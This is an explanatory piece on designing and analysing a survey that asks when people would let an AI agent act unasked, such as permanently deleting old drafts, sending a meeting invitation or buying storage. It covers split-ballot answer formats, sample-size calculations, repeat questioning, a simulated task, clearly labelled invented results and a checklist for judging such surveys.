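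> Maria has an AI agent on her work computer. She tells it, "Tidy up my project folder." The folder contains 30 drafts of reports that she finished more than two years ago. Nobody has opened the drafts since, and nobody else uses the folder. The agent plans to delete the drafts permanently, and there is no backup. The finished reports will stay in the folder, and Maria will see a list of what the agent deleted. May the agent do this?

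> Tom has an AI agent that can use his email and calendar. He tells it, "Find a time next week when Priya and I can meet." Priya is a colleague who doesn't use an AI agent. Her calendar shows that she is free on Tuesday at ten. The agent plans to send her an invitation for that time in Tom's name. Tom can cancel the meeting later, but Priya will already have received the invitation. A copy will stay in Tom's sent mail. May the agent send the invitation?

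Tom asked the agent to find a time, so sending an invitation goes beyond the request. Respondents can decide whether it is part of the job.

Another deletion situation is the same as Maria's, except that the drafts go to the Trash, where she can restore them for 30 days. The two are modeled on DelegationBench's matched pairs. Each respondent judges one situation of each kind, so nobody sees both versions and guesses what the researcher is testing.

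### Three sets of answers

The researcher randomly assigns each person to one of three answer formats. Each person keeps the same format throughout, because someone who has seen the option "ask first" might think of it when a later question doesn't include it.

| Format | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Act or stop | "Yes, it may go ahead" or "No, it must leave this alone" |
| Act, ask or never | The same two, or "Only if it asks first and waits for an answer" |
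| With "depends on" | The same three, or "It depends on…", with a box for the reason |

This is a split-ballot experiment, in which randomly chosen groups answer different versions of a question. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any difference in their answers beyond chance comes from the version they saw. Each format adds one answer option and keeps the rest of the wording the same. If she had changed the first option too, she couldn't tell which change had affected the responses.

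Pew used the same method to ask whether Donald Trump or Democratic leaders in Congress should take the lead in solving the country's problems. One group could choose only between the two. Another could also answer "both", and 54% did.

Yan warns against treating "ask" as a neutral compromise, because it leaves the owner to decide every time. The option includes the words "and waits for an answer" to remind respondents that asking causes a delay. The researcher also reverses the order of the answers for half of the people in each format, in case some favour whatever comes first.

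### How many people she needs

She wants to detect a ten-point difference between two formats in the share of people who say the agent may go ahead. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the standard formula for comparing two shares, p₁ and p₂:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level. If the format made no difference, she would wrongly report one 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. If the true difference is ten points, she has an 80% chance of detecting it and a 20% chance of missing it. The calculation has six steps:

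1. Answers vary most when opinion is evenly split, so she plans for shares near 50%. Each format then contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the two together contribute 0.5.
2. The first bracket is 2.8, and its square is 7.84.
3. The difference is 0.10, and its square is 0.01.
4. She needs 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.01 = 392 answers per situation and format.
5. With 40 situations, that is 15,680 answers per format. Each person judges ten situations, so she needs 1,568 people per format.
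6. With three formats, she needs 4,704 people.

*Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) points out that halving the difference to be detected quadruples the required sample. Detecting a five-point difference would therefore take 18,816 people. Fowler (2004) compared question versions in a telephone survey with only about 75 people per version. By the same formula, a test of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 23 points or more, which is enough to catch badly worded questions but not enough for this survey.

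Hickey and colleagues give 1/√n as a rule of thumb for the margin of error of a single percentage. With 392 answers, that is about five percentage points either way. If the researcher had recruited volunteers online instead, AAPOR would expect her either to explain the statistical model behind any margin of error she reported or to report none.

Some people will skip questions or fail the quality checks. If she expects to lose 10%, she divides the required sample size by 0.9 and recruits about 5,230 people. This keeps the sample large enough, but it doesn't correct for any difference between the people she loses and the people she keeps.

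Comparing the first two formats on all 40 situations would produce two false alarms on average even if the format never mattered. She could keep the chance of any false alarm near 5% by dividing the significance level by 40, but then she would need about 830 answers per situation and format. She keeps 392 answers and treats an isolated ten-point difference as needing a second check.

With a quarter of the budget, she should use fewer situations and still collect 392 answers for each. If everyone judges the same ten situations, she would need only 1,176 people across the three formats.

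### What repeated answers change

The 15,680 answers in each format come from 1,568 people, and whether this matters depends on the comparison. For Maria's drafts, each of the 392 answers in a format comes from a different person, and another 392 people answer in the next format, so the formula applies unchanged.

It doesn't apply to an average over all 40 situations. Some people are permissive about everything and others about nothing, so a person's tenth answer adds less information than a new person's first. A standard correction gives the factor by which this reduces the useful number of answers:

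factor = 1 + (answers per person − 1) × correlation between one person's answers

If that correlation is 0.2, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, and the effective sample size is 15,680 / 2.8 = 5,600 answers. Gan recommends simulation for more complicated analyses. The researcher would invent data with a known difference, run her planned analysis on them, repeat this at least 1,000 times, and count how often the analysis detects the difference.

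Asking the same people to judge both the permanent deletion and the move to the Trash can also improve precision, because their general permissiveness would affect both answers and largely cancel out of the comparison. But as *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (2026) cautions, greater precision doesn't remove carryover, where one question influences the answer to the next. Someone who had just allowed the move to the Trash might refuse the permanent deletion mainly to mark the contrast. The researcher gives up some precision to avoid this.

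Carryover could still occur between situations of different kinds, so she shows them in random order. In each format she can then compare the 1,568 answers people gave first with the 14,112 they gave later. When Pew's researchers find a significant order effect, they typically report only the answers of people who saw the question first. Following that practice would leave this survey with about 39 answers per situation, so she should look for order effects in a pilot.

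### Asking again and watching what people do

Two weeks later, 600 people from the "act, ask or never" format judge the same ten situations again, which gives about 150 second answers per situation. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) recommend repeating a question within the same session. None of their 9,472 respondents reported noticing the repetition, but those questions were dense tables comparing two options. Maria's drafts are easier to remember, so people asked again after ten minutes might just repeat their first answer.

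For comparison, Clayton and colleagues found that when people answered ordinary survey questions twice, about a week apart, they gave the same answer 87% to 97% of the time. When people chose again between the same two complicated profiles moments later, they made the same choice only about 75% of the time.

Clayton and colleagues also show how to correct a percentage for such wavering. Suppose people give an answer that doesn't match their real view with probability τ, independently each time. Then:

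share who answer the same way twice = 1 − 2τ(1 − τ)

corrected share = (observed share − τ) / (1 − 2τ)

If 82% of people answer the same way twice, τ is 0.1. An observed 33% then becomes (0.33 − 0.1) / 0.8, or about 29%. But some people will have changed their minds after two weeks, and the formula counts those changes as errors, so the correction may go too far.

For the simulated task, 400 other people from the same format supervise an agent on a practice computer. They first write and revise a short text, so that the drafts in the folder are their own. They also receive $10 and keep whatever the agent doesn't spend. The agent then tidies up, arranges a meeting and runs short of storage space. Along the way it comes to three actions that the researcher chose before seeing any survey results.

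For a random half of these people, the agent asks before each of the three actions. For the other half, it acts and then reports what it did, and the person marks each action as "fine" or "not what I wanted". The second version is closer to the survey question, which was whether the agent may act on its own.

The researcher shouldn't expect people's survey answers to match what happens later perfectly, since in two of Yan's three permission designs, outcomes agreed with people's earlier preferences about 75% of the time. Each participant had a one in four chance of judging any given situation in the survey, so for each situation, about 100 of the 400 participants can be compared with their own earlier answers. Comparing those 100 with the other 300 shows whether answering the question changed what people did.

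### Three invented results

The next table gives invented results for the two situations above and a third, in which the agent buys extra storage for $8 because the disk is full. Of the respondents who answered in the "act, ask or never" format, 40% use an AI agent.

| Invented result | Buys storage for $8 | Sends Priya an invitation | Permanently deletes old drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Act or stop:** may go ahead | 9% | 56% | 58% |
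| **Act, ask or never:** may go ahead | 6% | 52% | 33% |
| Must ask first | 85% | 43% | 57% |
| Must leave it alone | 9% | 5% | 10% |
| **With "depends on":** may go ahead | 5% | 49% | 25% |
| Must ask first | 80% | 38% | 40% |
| Must leave it alone | 8% | 4% | 8% |
| Depends | 7% | 9% | 27% |
| **Agent users:** may go ahead (act, ask or never) | 7% | 72% | 36% |
| **Non-users:** may go ahead (act, ask or never) | 5% | 38% | 31% |
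| **Two weeks later:** same answer on whether it may go ahead | 95% | 88% | 82% |
| **Simulation:** approved when the agent asked | 46% | 91% | 71% |
| **Simulation:** objected when it acted unasked | 79% | 30% | 49% |

At least nine in ten people don't want the agent to pay for the storage on its own, whichever answers they can choose from and whether or not they use an agent. The supplier can therefore make asking first the default with little risk. But it can't conclude that people want to approve every purchase, since they might feel differently about spending 50 cents or paying a monthly bill. The results also don't mean that people oppose buying storage, because nearly half approved when the agent asked.

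Agent users and non-users differ by 34 points on the invitation, with a margin of error of about nine points. The overall figure of 52% describes neither group, and it would change if more people started using agents. Because the groups have only 157 and 235 people, the survey could easily miss a difference between them of less than about 14 points.

A survey of customers alone would have put support at 72%. The researcher can't conclude that using an agent makes people more permissive, because she didn't assign anyone to use one, and users may also be younger or send more invitations. If the supplier lets the agent act without asking only when 80% of people say it may, the agent will ask first by default. With a lower threshold, the supplier would have to decide how much the views of people like Priya should count, and it can't get that answer from the survey. A follow-up could test whether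 non-users mind less when the invitation says that an agent sent it.

With two answers to choose from, a majority would let the agent delete the drafts, but with three, only a third would, and most people want it to ask. The drop of 25 points has a margin of error of about seven, so it would pass even the stricter test for 40 comparisons. If everyone who chose "go ahead" or "leave this alone" from the three answers would have chosen the same from two, the 57% who want the agent to ask are made up of 25 points who would otherwise have said yes and 32 who would have said no. The headline "58% would let AI delete old files" would therefore report the two-answer result accurately but mislead readers about what people want.

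Suppose that 71 of the 106 people (27%) who answered "it depends" wrote that it depends on whether there is a backup, and that 79% of respondents offered three answers would let the agent move the same drafts to the Trash. The supplier could then let the agent move old drafts to the Trash without asking, provided it accepts a figure that falls short of the 80% threshold by much less than the margin of error. The agent should still ask before deleting anything permanently.

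The simulation supports asking before permanent deletion. Most people approved it when the agent asked, but about half objected when it hadn't.

### Judging someone else's survey

AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) lists 12 things researchers should publish with their results, including the exact wording, the sponsor, how they found respondents, how they weighted the answers, and any use of AI. *Surveys in clinical research* recommends CROSS, a checklist for reporting surveys, as an alternative to two older guidelines that have limitations. Researchers who disclose everything on such a list may still have asked the wrong question, so the checklist below also covers whether the survey supports the conclusion.

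| Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| What exactly did people read, and what came just before it? | The report gives only a paraphrase of the question |
| Does the question match the conclusion? | People said what they would prefer, and the report says what they would permit |
| Could people choose every realistic action? | The agent could have asked first, but nobody could say that it should |
| Who had a chance to take part? | Only volunteers or current users did, or a language model supplied some answers |
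| How many different people judged each situation? | The report gives only a total number of answers |
| How many people gave each answer, overall and in each important group? | The report gives only an average or a ranking |
| Did the researchers test another wording, ask anyone twice or observe what people did? | A close result rests on one question that people answered once |
| Does the conclusion stay within the situations and people studied? | A result about old drafts has become a rule for all files |
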